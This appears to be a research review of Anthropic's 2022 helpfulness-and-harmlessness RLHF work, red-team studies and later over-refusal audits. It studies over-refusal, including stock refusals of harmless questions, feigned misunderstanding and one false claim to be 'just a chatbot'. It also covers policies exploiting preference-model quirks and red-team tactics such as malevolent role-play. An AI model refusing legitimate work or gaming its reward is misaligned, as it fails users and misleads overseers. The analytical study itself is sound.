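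Elo scores have no natural zero either. In April the zero was the 52-billion-parameter context-distilled model from which the largest policies started. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) set the zero at a partly trained 175-billion-parameter helpful-only model, so its plot shows what later training added but not what helpfulness training had already done. A model can have the best harmlessness rating of those tested and still be fairly harmful.

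### Why the reward was no substitute

The preference model's score predicts what people will choose, but for the online policies, Bai and colleagues found that the predicted Elo scores were much higher than those from workers' actual choices. Comparing these policies by reward alone, without workers, would therefore have inflated their Elo scores.

Much of the discrepancy arose because the two measurements used different conversations. In the reward measurements, a policy wrote one reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the tests with workers, the two competing models wrote every reply. When the researchers had the preference model score the actual test conversations, its predictions came considerably closer to the workers' choices. Counting only which reply the preference model ranked higher, not by how much, made little difference. The remaining discrepancy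 suggests that the policies had learned to write some replies that the preference model rated more highly than people did.

### The April 2022 result

Workers who judged only helpfulness preferred the helpful-only policies to the HH ones. The HH policies won by a wide margin on harmlessness. Bai and colleagues described the helpful-only policies as "far easier to red-team" and the HH policies as very helpful and much less harmful. Both kinds became much more helpful than the context-distilled model during training, so the HH policies kept most of their gain in helpfulness despite the harmlessness data.

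The opening plot of the April paper includes both policies trained on the static dataset and the later online ones, and a fair comparison has to separate the two groups. In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained two helpful-only policies on equal amounts of data with identical settings. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the base batch, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three batches. Workers preferred the policy trained on all three. So if a helpful-only policy beats an HH policy on helpfulness, fresher data may be part of the reason, unless both were trained on the same batches.

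The size of the gap also depends on the choice of HH policy. By changing the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, the researchers could produce models that avoided almost every sensitive topic or models that almost always engaged. They had shifted the balance towards helpfulness by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. A more cautious HH policy would presumably have had a bigger lead on harmlessness and been further behind on helpfulness.

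Bai and colleagues thought the HH policies were less helpful than the helpful-only ones partly because the red-team data rarely showed a good way to handle a harmful request. They still expected caution to reduce performance slightly even with better data.

### Above or below the starting model

None of this shows that training for helpfulness made a model more harmful. Suppose the context-distilled model scores 0 on harmlessness and the HH policy scores 150. A helpful-only policy would be much easier to red-team than the HH policy whether it scored 30 or −80. Helpfulness training would have made the model a bit more harmless if the score were 30, but more harmful if it were −80.

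The April paper plots harmlessness scores relative to the starting model, but its text doesn't give the helpful-only policy's score or state whether it was above or below zero. The discussion says that systems trained only to be helpful "become easier to use for harmful ends", which suggests, but doesn't establish, that they became less harmless than the starting model. A model can also become easier to misuse because it is more competent, even if it has become more polite and workers rate it as less harmful overall.

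### The comparison with professional writers

Bai and colleagues also compared both policies with human writers. They hired the writers on Upwork, separately from the crowdworkers, based on their previous work and reviews, and asked them to write near-ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. The researchers removed the assistant's last reply from each conversation and had the best online HH policy and the best online helpful-only policy each generate 17 replacements. They ranked each policy's replies with the HH preference model and used the middle one. Crowdworkers then compared these replies with the writer's original.

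Human judges preferred the HH policy to the writers 56% of the time and the helpful-only policy to the writers 51% of the time. These rates correspond to Elo leads of about 42 and 7 points, which would make the HH policy more helpful by 35 points. That contradicts the main tests, in which workers found the helpful-only policy more helpful.

The researchers attributed the inconsistency to the writers' prompts, which presumably differed from what crowdworkers usually ask. They kept the original ranking of the two policies and showed the writers on their plot as a wide band. Chance could also be involved, since it takes roughly 800 judgements per model to detect a difference of five percentage points clearly. Using the HH preference model to choose the helpful-only policy's replies may also have affected the result, although picking the middle reply rather than the best one should have limited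 the effect.

Bai and colleagues did not think the result showed that their models wrote as well as professionals. They considered many of the prompts "softball questions", such as a request to explain fracking, and thought few of the conversations resembled ones that would have much practical value. The workers could also miss mistakes. In one example, the HH policy corrected a paragraph about a shopping trip but then listed among its corrections a confusion between "shop" and "shoppe" that was not in the text.

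The writer comparison provides very little evidence about harm. The prompts were hardly adversarial, so the helpful-only policy had few chances to do anything the HH policy would have refused.

### The December 2022 rerun

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues repeated the side-by-side tests with their newer models. They collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness, covering 24 snapshots, or copies of the models saved at different stages of training. Some snapshots came from models trained on harmlessness labels from an AI system.

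Each snapshot took part in about 680 harmlessness comparisons on average, since every comparison involves two snapshots. If the comparisons were spread evenly, the standard error on a snapshot's rating would be at least 13 Elo points, and more if choices within one conversation tend to go the same way. A difference of 10 or 20 points between individual snapshots is therefore weak evidence that one is more harmless than the other.

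As in April, the helpful-only model was both more helpful and more harmful than the HH model, but the gap in harmlessness was much smaller. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives approximate scores.

| Judged on | Helpful-only | HH | Implied result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 145 | 100 | Workers prefer helpful-only 56% of the time |
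| Harmlessness | −50 | 0 | Workers prefer HH 57% of the time |

A 57% win rate is a much smaller difference than "far easier to red-team" suggests, but the scores are rough. Zero on this scale is the rating of a third model, which the researchers had trained on answers revised to remove harmful content. Bai and colleagues wrote that the HH model was more harmless than this third model, so the HH model should score somewhat above zero, at least at its best, and the real gap may be larger than 50 points.

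The DeepLearning.AI article suggests that the helpful-only model scored higher on helpfulness because it helped more with harmful prompts. This may have contributed, but the test conversations resembled those in the training data, where workers on the helpfulness task mostly asked for ordinary help. It seems more likely that some of the HH model's caution carried over to harmless requests.

### How harmlessness changed during training

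Bai and colleagues also used the snapshots to track each model's harmlessness rating through training. Both models' ratings fell in the later stages, and the researchers offered a different explanation for each decline.

Anthropic's researchers thought the helpful-only model was becoming more willing to help with dangerous tasks, and gave a question about making anthrax as an example. This would be expected from the preference-model tests, since the model was trained on red-team prompts and rewarded only for helpfulness.

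The researchers suspected that the HH model was becoming more evasive. Workers in this test had instructions to prefer a thoughtful reply to a stock refusal when both were equally harmless, so a model that increasingly repeated the same refusals would lose comparisons without becoming more harmful. On a separate measure of absolute harmfulness, the HH model became less harmful during training while the helpful-only model became more harmful, which supports this reading.

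The early part of the helpful-only curve matters as much for the main question. A decline only in the later stages implies that the rating held steady or rose earlier. An early rise would be easy to explain, because the December policies started from plain pretrained models, which had never learned to act as an assistant and might answer an insult with another. A little helpfulness training would make such a model more coherent and polite, which workers would probably judge less harmful.

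The paper's text doesn't give the size of any early rise or state whether the helpful-only model finished above or below the pretrained model. It states that the model trained on revised answers was more harmless than both, but that doesn't show which of the two ranked higher. If the rating did rise before it fell, helpfulness training first made the model more polite and then more compliant, and whether it made the model more or less harmful overall would depend on when the researchers stopped training.

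### What the new instruction changed

According to the December paper, workers in April had simply chosen the more harmless reply. A stock refusal does well under that rule because it contains nothing to object to. Under the December instruction, workers choosing among harmless replies were to prefer those that explained what was wrong with the request. Bai and colleagues believed this change raised the helpful-only model's scores, lowered the HH model's, and accounted for most of the reduction in the gap between them.

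A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the HH model answers 100 red-team messages with "I can't answer that", while the helpful-only model gives harmful help in 50 cases and declines with a sensible explanation in the other 50. The HH model wins the first 50 under either instruction. In the other 50, both replies are harmless, so workers with no further guidance might split evenly, which would give the HH model 75 wins and a lead of about 190 Elo points. Under the December instruction, the HH model would lose all of those 50, and the two models would have the same rating even though the helpful-only model gave harmful help in half the cases.

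The December harmlessness score therefore reflects both how much harm a model does and how well it declines. This makes it reasonable for choosing an assistant to release, since people prefer a refusal with an explanation to one without. But it is a poor measure of how often a helpful-only model assists with something dangerous, because two models with equal scores could differ seriously in how often they do so. The April score is better suited to that purpose, but it could also reward a model for refusing to discuss a sensitive subject it could have discussed safely.

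Bai and colleagues did not have workers judge the same replies under both instructions, which would have tested their explanation. Several other things had also changed since April, including the company that supplied the workers, now Surge AI, and the pretrained models, which were better. Even small changes in conditions can affect Elo gaps. In the April paper, the gaps between context-distilled models were smaller than those between similar prompted models in 2021. The researchers suspected that this was due to a change in how they sampled replies and to workers expecting more after using better models.

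At least one of the December changes should have widened the gap, because training on red-team prompts for helpfulness alone gave the new helpful-only model more training in complying than its April counterpart had. The gap shrank anyway, which makes the instruction a more plausible cause, though the new workers may have contributed.

Human judges preferred the HH model on harmlessness even though their instructions counted against its stock refusals. When both replies were harmless, those instructions would usually have favoured the helpful-only model, so the HH model's lead most likely came from turns where the helpful-only model's reply was harmful and the HH model's was not.

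## Red-team success scores during training

To produce a red-team success score, a worker attacks a single model for a whole conversation, then rates how successful the attack was, from 0 ("Not successful") to 4 ("Very successful"). This score is absolute, whereas a harmlessness rating built from side-by-side choices can rise or fall just because the model is compared with different models. If every model in a study complied with every harmful request, they would all score near 4, but their Elo scores might all be zero.

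Anthropic collected tens of thousands of these ratings in 2022, but none for a helpful-only model. Its researchers later trained a network to predict the ratings and used it to score both helpful-only and helpful-and-harmless policies.

### The red-team study

Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 attacks from 324 workers in the United States between November 2021 and June 2022. Each worker wrote a short plan of attack and then talked to the assistant, usually for one to four turns, without knowing which model was replying. The researchers assigned the models at random, which mattered because about 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, and some were much better at attacking than others. The main results held when the researchers adjusted for the individual worker, the labour platform and how harmful the plan sounded.

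There were four types of model, each with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters.

| Type | How it worked | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model shown one example conversation | 5,152 |
| Prompted | A language model shown the 14 invented conversations, or distilled from them | 21,957 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies, and a preference model picked the 2 least harmful | 3,981 |
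| RLHF | The prompted model after reinforcement learning on the same preference model's scores | 7,871 |

The preference model in the last two rows was trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, so the "RLHF" models here are HH models. None of the twelve models was a helpful-only policy, so the study can't show whether training for helpfulness alone makes a model easier or harder to attack. Readers could easily cite it as if it did, because largely the same team published it four months after the April paper and used the same family of models.

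### What the attacks found

Workers reported success in about 35% of attacks overall. By their ratings, the rejection-sampling models were the hardest to attack, though Ganguli and colleagues thought this was probably because those models tended to be evasive. The ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type of model.

The study's best-known finding is that RLHF models become steadily harder to attack as they grow, while the other three types show a flat trend. This finding comes from a different measure, in which a preference model scored every reply in a conversation and the lowest score became the conversation's score. On this measure, the RLHF models matched the rejection-sampling models at 52 billion parameters.

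Ganguli and colleagues acknowledged that they had trained the RLHF models to do well on this score. They had also matched each policy with a preference model of its own size, so the larger policies were trained with better preference models. The trend could mean that larger policies gave fewer harmful replies, or that they were better at getting a good score. The workers' ratings, which would help decide between these explanations, don't show the trend, so the evidence that HH training protects larger models better is fairly weak.

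Models prompted with the 14 conversations were no harder to attack than the plain ones. This surprised the researchers, because the conversations had reduced toxic output in earlier tests on a fixed set of prompts. The April helpful-only policies started from a model context-distilled on those conversations, and any caution this gave them probably did little to stop a determined attacker.

Red-team attacks that asked for advice on committing violence seemed to succeed more often than attempts to provoke offensive language. Attacks involving non-violent wrongdoing, such as lying and cheating, also succeeded relatively often, perhaps because they were subtler.

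In their own informal tests, Ganguli and colleagues could get harmful output from the RLHF model by asking it to play a malevolent character. They described this as exploiting the model's helpfulness, so willingness to follow instructions could be a weakness even in a model trained on harmlessness data. These attacks are not in the released dataset, and the researchers gave no success rate for them.

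### How far the raters agreed

To find out whether other people would call the same attacks successful, the researchers took 500 conversations with the 52-billion-parameter prompted model and 500 with the RLHF model of that size. Three reviewers rated each one on the same scale as the original attacker. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

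$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is how often pairs of raters agreed, and $P_e$ is how often they would agree if they rated at random with the same overall frequencies. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers, measured by kappa, was 0.32 on the five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers counted scores of 3 and 4 as success and lower scores as failure. If raters called 35% of attacks successful, two of them would agree by chance 54.5% of the time (0.35² + 0.65²), and a kappa of 0.49 would mean they actually agreed about 77% of the time.

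Such random disagreement mostly averages out over thousands of attacks, especially since a strict worker was as likely to get one model as another. Errors that most workers share are more serious. Ganguli and colleagues were unsure whether their workers knew enough to judge answers about weapons or drug-making. In an example from the December paper, an assistant recommends a made-up app for getting into a neighbour's wifi. A worker could reasonably rate that attack a success, although the advice is useless.

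Wording can also affect ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that people's harm ratings differed by as much as 100 points between prompts that expressed the same dangerous content in different words. A fluent, confident reply might likewise seem more harmful than a clumsy one with the same information. This is a particular concern here because training for helpfulness makes replies more fluent.

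In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) distinguish between whether a model did what the attacker asked and whether its output could cause harm. They applied eight automated evaluators to the same 1,040 replies from two models. The measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the evaluator and the model. One evaluator rated the first model as more vulnerable and another the second, while human labels showed little difference between the two models.

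Wan and colleagues also showed that the cutoff can affect the success rate. With one evaluator that scored from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 or more counted as success and 1.3% when only 5 did. The cutoff made little difference for another evaluator, whose scores clustered at the two ends of its scale. The 2022 workers' ratings also clustered at the ends, with peaks at 0 and 4, so the cutoff probably matters little for them.

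Under the 2022 instructions, the score measured how successful the worker had been at getting the assistant to "say something bad", which is closer to compliance than to real-world harm. This makes the score useful for studying the effects of helpfulness training, which should change compliance most. It is less suitable for estimating how dangerous the resulting model would be.

### Scoring the helpful-only policy

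For the December paper, Bai and colleagues trained a language model to read a full conversation and predict the attacker's rating. Training minimised the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(f(x_i) - y_i\bigr)^2$$

where $x_i$ is a conversation, $y_i$ is its rating from 0 to 4, and $f(x_i)$ is the prediction. The prediction that minimises this error is the average rating that workers would give. If half of them would rate a conversation 0 and the other half 4, the best prediction is 2, although nobody would call the attack half successful. A middling score may therefore mean that raters would disagree, or that the model can't tell which way they would go.

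The researchers then hand-picked 64 red-team prompts that they had held out of training. At various points in training, they had each policy write 256 replies to each prompt and averaged the predicted ratings. The helpful-only policy became more harmful during training, while the HH policy became progressively less harmful. Bai and colleagues give no figures for these changes in the text, so the size of the effect is unclear.

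The red-team success scores are the most direct evidence from 2022 on whether helpfulness training makes a model more harmful or merely fails to make it less so. Both policies started from the same model and were given the same prompts, so their different rewards are the obvious explanation for the difference in their scores. By this measure, the helpful-only policy also seems to have become more harmful than the starting model on these prompts.

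Part of the rise in scores may reflect the model's growing competence, because an attacker who gets a muddled reply from a plain pretrained model will give it a low rating. Even so, the trained policy would be more useful to an attacker than its starting model.

The result for the helpful-only policy is also less circular than that for the HH policy. The HH policy's reward came from a preference model trained on workers' judgements in the same kind of red-team conversation, so one would expect its predicted ratings to fall. Nobody trained the helpful-only policy to be more or less harmful.

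### How far the result can be trusted

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that two attack success rates are comparable only if the quantities they estimate are meaningful to compare and each rate measures its quantity accurately. The December test does well on the first condition because both policies were given the same prompts and scored by the same model.

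Comparing the December scores with the raw success rates in the earlier study would be less sound. Bai and colleagues say the absolute ratings came from conversations with one reply per turn, but Ganguli and colleagues showed workers two replies from the same model and had them pick the worse one. If a model gives a harmful reply 20% of the time, at least one of two independent replies will be harmful 36% of the time. This should matter less for the scoring model, which rates the conversation that actually took place.

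Bai and colleagues warned that the scores may not be well calibrated, because each worker may use the 0–4 scale differently. If workers generally rated too high or too low, every score would shift in the same direction and the trends would remain. A bias towards giving fluent replies higher scores would be a more serious problem, because it could make the helpful-only policy look more harmful as its writing improved. The HH policy presumably became more fluent too, yet its score fell, so fluency alone is unlikely to explain both trends.

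The scoring model was probably also not trained on any conversations with a helpful-only policy. If it was trained on the ratings that Ganguli and colleagues collected, all its examples came from the four types in the table. Those included plenty of examples of compliance, but the model's predictions may be less accurate for the late helpful-only policy, whose replies would be the least like its training examples.

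The choice of prompts is a larger weakness. Each average covers 16,384 replies, so random variation between replies adds little error. Even if the predicted ratings had a standard deviation of 2, the largest the scale allows, the error would be about 2/√16,384, or 0.016 points. But there were only 64 prompts. If the average rating varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, sampling 64 of them would give an error of about 0.125 points. Using the same prompts throughout training removes some of this error from comparisons between snapshots, but it doesn't make a hand-picked set representative, and Bai and colleagues do not explain how they picked it.

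With fixed prompts, the test also ends once the policy replies, whereas a human attacker who meets a refusal can rephrase the request or try another approach. The two kinds of test can give different results, as they did for the 14 conversations, which looked effective on fixed prompts but made no clear difference against live attackers. This limitation seems to cast more doubt on the HH policy's improvement than on the helpful-only policy's decline, since a model that complies with a fixed prompt has already failed.

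An average score is also a poor measure of the risk from persistent attackers. A policy that gives harmful help in 5% of its replies to a prompt may have a low average score, but someone who tries the prompt ten times has about a 40% chance of getting that help at least once.

The result applies to the December helpful-only policy, whose training included red-team prompts. The April helpful-only policies were rarely trained on such prompts, so they might have shown a smaller rise or none.

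### Why absolute and relative scores can differ

A policy can win most pairwise comparisons against an earlier version of itself and still be more harmful on average, because a win counts the same however bad the losing reply is. Suppose the earlier version is mildly rude in reply to all of ten red-team messages, and each reply gets a harmfulness rating of 1. The later version answers seven of them politely and harmlessly, for a rating of 0, and gives full dangerous help with the other three, for a rating of 4. The later version wins seven of the ten comparisons, equivalent to a lead of about 147 Elo points, but its average harmfulness rating is 1.2, up from 1.0.

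Something like this may have happened early in the helpful-only policy's training, if growing politeness kept its Elo score up while it became more willing to help with dangerous requests. In the later stages, both measures indicate that it became more harmful.

For the helpful-and-harmless (HH) policy, the side-by-side tests and the attackers' reported success disagree in the later stages of training, probably because the instructions for the side-by-side tests penalized stock refusals. An attacker who gets only stock refusals has little reason to report success.

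## Stock refusals and what caused them

Ordinary users also got the stock refusals that frustrated attackers. At an earlier stage of the April 2022 project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question. The models advised users who expressed even mild displeasure to seek therapy or other professional help. The researchers thought this greatly limited the models' usefulness.

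Evasiveness and over-refusal are separate faults. A model is evasive when it avoids a question with a stock reply instead of engaging with it or explaining the refusal. It over-refuses when it declines or deflects a request it could have answered without harm. Replying "I can't answer that" to a question about bombs is evasive, but it is an over-refusal only if the question was harmless.

### What the refusals looked like

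After a partial fix, the final online HH model still had some of this behaviour. Bai and colleagues published its answers to 40 questions from PALMS, a 2021 project with questions on sensitive subjects such as abuse, race and terrorism. To avoid choosing flattering examples, they printed the middle-ranked of 17 answers to each question, as they did in the comparison with professional writers. They left out empty answers, which the model sometimes gave to sensitive questions, so the samples may slightly understate how evasive it was.

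Nine of the 40 answers begin "I'm sorry, I don't understand the question", although the questions were clear. One user had asked whether to join ISIS. Another had asked what to do if they no longer wanted to live, and the model asked them to clarify. In a separate set of samples, the model answered a question about how to steal from a grocery store by saying it was "just a chatbot designed to help with simple product queries", which was untrue.

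The model engaged with most of the 40 questions. It gave sensible advice to someone whose husband was violent, and it answered a question about same-sex marriage after saying it had no personal opinions. It also recommended oregano and clove oil for a kidney infection. Its caution seems to have depended more on whether a question sounded offensive than on how much harm a bad answer could do.

The HH model in the December paper also gave stock refusals. In the samples Bai and colleagues show, it answered a question about the best career path for a woman with "Sorry, I'm unable to provide responses to this". It also refused questions about the race of prisoners, about Muslims and about homeless people. The questions it refused tended to name a social group, while it gave full answers about depression and domestic abuse, which are also sensitive topics.

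Bai and colleagues also reported that, after one objectionable message, the earlier HH assistant could give evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. For example, a user who made a tasteless joke and then asked for help with a cover letter could get a refusal both times.

A likely cause is the training data. The preference model takes the whole conversation as input, and in the red-team data an objectionable message was usually part of a continuing attack. The model would therefore have been trained on few examples of a user who said something nasty and then asked for ordinary help.

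### Why refusing was easy to learn

In the April paper, Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimised these policies for harmlessness and under-optimised them for helpfulness. Over-optimisation means training a policy so far towards a high preference-model score that the score no longer reflects what people want.

Stock refusals arose because harmlessness was an easier task than helpfulness. A policy can probably score very well on a red-team prompt by replying "I can't answer that". It only has to detect that the request is harmful, and it can give the same reply whether the user wants help with a bank robbery or a racist joke. Helpful answers have to differ from one request to the next, as with a cover letter and a recipe, and each can always be better.

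The researchers then measured how far training had gone on each objective. They used a 52-billion-parameter preference model to score the replies in the helpfulness and red-team comparisons, which gave a typical range of scores for each kind. Next they trained a policy of the same size on that model's scores. At intervals they had the policy reply to new prompts of both kinds and compared its scores with the two ranges.

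The policy's scores on red-team prompts reached the upper tail of the range, where the training data had few examples, while its scores on helpfulness prompts stayed well within the range. Bai and colleagues expected such a policy to be very difficult to red-team but not very helpful.

Another experiment shows that high scores are also less reliable. The researchers split the comparison data in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used one of the models to train a policy. The two models gave the policy's replies similar scores up to roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other, because the policy had started to exploit that model's quirks.

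Reinforcement learning is supposed to produce better replies than those in the data, so a score in the upper tail isn't necessarily a fault. The audit by Chehbouni and colleagues also found that nearly 44% of the red-team replies labelled "less harmful" were still harmful, so a plain refusal would easily be better than many of them. The scores therefore support the diagnosis only when combined with the researchers' observation that the replies kept repeating the same few sentences. The measurements also came from an earlier stage of the project than most of the paper's results.

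Easy refusals can spread to harmless questions if the preference model is unsure what kind of conversation it is scoring. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it gives a question about divorce a weight of $p$ as a possible attack and $1-p$ as an ordinary request. In an attack, a refusal scores 2 points more than an answer. In an ordinary conversation, an answer scores 1 point more than a refusal. If the final score is the weighted average, refusing earns more when

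$$2p > 1 - p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The policy would then learn to refuse questions that look more like ordinary requests than attacks. The problem is worse when the policy is not very helpful, because the reward for a mediocre answer exceeds the reward for a refusal by less than a good answer's would.

### What the labels left out

Bai and colleagues considered collecting more red-team data as a remedy, since the policy had moved beyond most of the existing examples, but they saw a problem. If refusing to answer is the least harmful thing a model can do, the model has nothing better to learn from more examples.

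Anthropic's researchers wanted a more ambitious kind of harmless reply, in which the model explains why the request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. They called a model that could do this a "hostage negotiator". If someone wanted to rob a bank to pay off debts, it might point out who could get hurt and suggest where to find help with the debts. Such replies take about as much skill as ordinary helpful answers, so a model couldn't produce them by repeating one stock sentence.

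The red-team task gave the models little chance to learn how to respond well to harmful queries, because workers picked the more harmful reply and each conversation continued from it. Picking the worse reply lost no information in itself, since the researchers reversed the labels before training. The models learned from the data what to avoid, but Bai and colleagues wrote that beyond the first turn the models never learned what a sophisticated reply to a harmful query might be like.

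Discarding the comparisons with the weakest preferences may have widened the gap. A worker looking for harmful output has little reason to care whether a harmless reply is curt or thoughtful, so the discarded comparisons may have included many that could have been used to teach the difference.

In December, Bai and colleagues instead emphasized the earlier instructions, writing that crowdworkers had rewarded evasiveness because they were asked only about harm. They added that continuing conversations from the more harmful reply may also have contributed. Having workers continue from the less harmful reply would address only this second cause. As long as workers judge replies only on harm, a stock refusal will still do at least as well as a careful explanation.

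### The partial fix and the recommended one

In April, Bai and colleagues reduced the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. This gave the policy more practice at helping and less at refusing, but a stock refusal to a red-team prompt still received the same reward as before, which is probably why the fix was only partial.

The large share of helpfulness prompts may also have had a drawback. While training the final online model, Bai and colleagues checked how often the policy gave a higher average probability to the better of two replies. On the harmlessness comparisons, this rate did not seem to improve as training went on, and they suspected that the mix of prompts was responsible.

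The researchers recommended collecting new harmlessness data, with workers choosing the best possible reply to a harmful request. This would address both causes, because workers would have to value a good explanation and the conversation would continue from a reply in which the assistant behaves well.

In an early trial of a similar task, workers had to try to provoke harmful behaviour while picking the *least* harmful reply. Some found this confusing and made mistakes, so Bai and colleagues concluded that the new task would need clearer instructions.

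The December experiments did not test this remedy, because their HH model still learned from the old human labels. Anthropic had instead turned to constitutional training, in which an AI system supplied the harmlessness labels.

Bai and colleagues found a related problem with that method. Too much training could make the new models add boilerplate such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of their replies to red-team prompts. These models were almost never evasive, so the change of labels had removed the refusals, but over-optimisation still produced a stock reply. It therefore seems that over-optimisation made the earlier models' replies all alike, and that the labels made them refusals.

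### A real conflict or a fault in the data

If the way people labeled the data caused the stock refusals, better labels might remove the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness altogether. But the two objectives may conflict however carefully people label the data.

Helpfulness and harmlessness really conflict when the help itself would cause harm. Someone who asks how to make a poison will get less of what they asked for from any harmless reply, even a kind and well-argued one. If this conflict explains the loss of helpfulness, some loss should remain even with excellent data, and it should fall on dangerous requests. The conflict does not explain why a model would refuse a question about careers for women.

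If faulty labelling caused the stock refusals, the model would refuse some harmless questions because they resemble the red-team data, and would sometimes refuse without giving a reason. Different labels could then remove these refusals without making the model more harmful.

The career question clearly fits the labelling explanation. So do the nine replies that began with a claim not to understand, since such replies were common among the preferred ones in the red-team data. But labelling can't explain everything. When Tanwar and Atanasova tested preference models on pairs with proper refusals, those trained only for helpfulness still nearly always scored compliance with a dangerous request higher than refusal.

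In April, Bai and colleagues attributed part of the tension between helpfulness and harmlessness to their data, but expected some of it to remain even with better labels.

Chehbouni and colleagues blame the data and the simplified objectives for much more of the problem. They accept that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when someone asks for instructions on killing a person, but they don't think this excuses a model that refuses a safe question because it mentions a social group. They surveyed 100 of the most relevant papers citing the April work and found that half mentioned a trade-off or "alignment tax" that comes with safety. In their view, Bai and colleagues presented the trade-off as a limitation of their dataset, and later researchers came to treat it as inevitable.

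### What models learned from the public dataset

Chehbouni and colleagues also trained models on the public version of Anthropic's data. They chose three older language models that had not had extensive safety training, so that any refusals would probably come from the dataset. They trained each model on the helpfulness part alone, on the full dataset, and on a filtered version that excluded prompts containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

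For each version, they first trained the model to imitate the preferred replies. They then used Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected replies, without a separate preference model. They tested the resulting models on XSTest, generating 25 replies to each prompt and counting a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I'm sorry". Each cell in the table gives the refusal rate on safe prompts, then on unsafe ones.

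| Starting model | Helpfulness part only | Full dataset | Filtered dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% / 0.1% | 33.7% / 61.2% | 23.2% / 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% / 1.4% | 16.0% / 44.2% | 17.2% / 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% / 1.0% | 26.0% / 62.5% | 21.4% / 59.3% |

The models trained only on helpfulness almost never refused anything. This agrees with the preference-model tests, but the table has no figures for the models before training, so it doesn't show that helpfulness training removed any caution. Older language models of this size may have had hardly any caution to begin with.

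Training on the full dataset made the models refuse unsafe prompts much more often, but they also refused safe prompts more often. They could tell the two apart to some extent, since they refused unsafe prompts at roughly two to three times the rate of safe ones. But some of the refusals were failures, and the auditors noticed replies apologising for not understanding the question. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of replies from the GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset, against 0.1% for the helpfulness-only version. The auditors suspected that the models had learned these apologies from the many failed replies that workers had preferred.

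Anthropic's training probably taught stock refusals less directly. Its preference models learned only which of two replies was better, whereas the auditors first trained their models to copy the preferred replies, including the failed and harmful ones. The auditors' results may therefore exaggerate the effect of the data on Anthropic's own models. Still, the online HH model gave nearly the same apology in nine of its 40 published answers, so imitation can't be the only cause of stock refusals.

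The phrase-matching also introduces some errors. It would count an apology followed by an answer as a refusal, and it would miss a refusal that uses none of the listed phrases.

The filtered dataset tested whether models had come to associate certain groups with harm. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the red-team part of the data, and "old", "young" and "American" in the helpfulness part. The table alone only weakly supports this idea. Filtering lowered GPT-2's refusals of safe prompts by 11 points and of unsafe prompts by 12, so the model may just have become less likely to refuse in general. Pythia's refusals of safe prompts rose slightly.

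In a second, more convincing test, Chehbouni and colleagues put each of the 50 identity terms into each of the 50 XSTest prompts about discrimination, which made 2,500 prompts. The GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people. For "young" and "older", the rates were 30% and 20%. Filtering lowered the refusal rate for almost every term.

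The labelling explanation predicts these large differences between safe questions that differ only in the group they name, if it covers the choice of both prompts and replies. Workers supplied the attacks, and many were about the same few groups. A real conflict between helping and avoiding harm would not produce such large differences.

### Why "less harmful" is not "harmless"

Chehbouni and colleagues also raise a broader objection, based on the labels themselves. Users of the dataset tend to treat a preferred red-team reply as an example of harmless behaviour, but often the worker had only chosen between a harmful reply and a less harmful one. They call this an "illusion of choice".

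The auditors also object to using a single label for all kinds of harm. When they grouped the workers' prompts by topic, they found theft, drugs, violence, privacy, sexual content and racist language, along with prompts that weren't really attacks, such as a question about whether time only flows forward. Every comparison counts equally in training, however serious the harm. They think problems as different as leaking private data and insulting a minority need separate treatment, with expertise in each.

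The objection is strongest against training a model to copy the preferred replies or using them as a safety benchmark. It is weaker against Anthropic's original use, because a preference model needs only judgements of which reply is better. Even so, a model can learn little about good replies from these judgements when the data contains so few good ones. The audit is also limited because only one person labelled each conversation, and another might have labelled them differently.

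### Over-refusal in current models

Models in 2026 do much better on the kinds of test that exposed this problem. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave 5,914 harmless prompts from public benchmarks to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models did so well on the older over-refusal benchmarks that they had little room for improvement.

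Models still did not always fully answer requests for a critical opinion. Jordan asked nine models 60 questions about which institution of a given kind, in the model's opinion, best fitted an allegation. The rate of full answers ranged from 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 58.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sol. Jordan had kept only questions that another model, Claude Opus 5, refused at least once in four tries, so the figures are weak evidence of how often ordinary users are refused. Declining to accuse a real institution may also be sensible.

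In a further test, Jordan took 265 refused requests for something usable, such as instructions, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. Of these, 263 were no longer refused. The original refusals seem to have depended on what the answer would provide, whereas the 2022 models often refused because of the subject alone.

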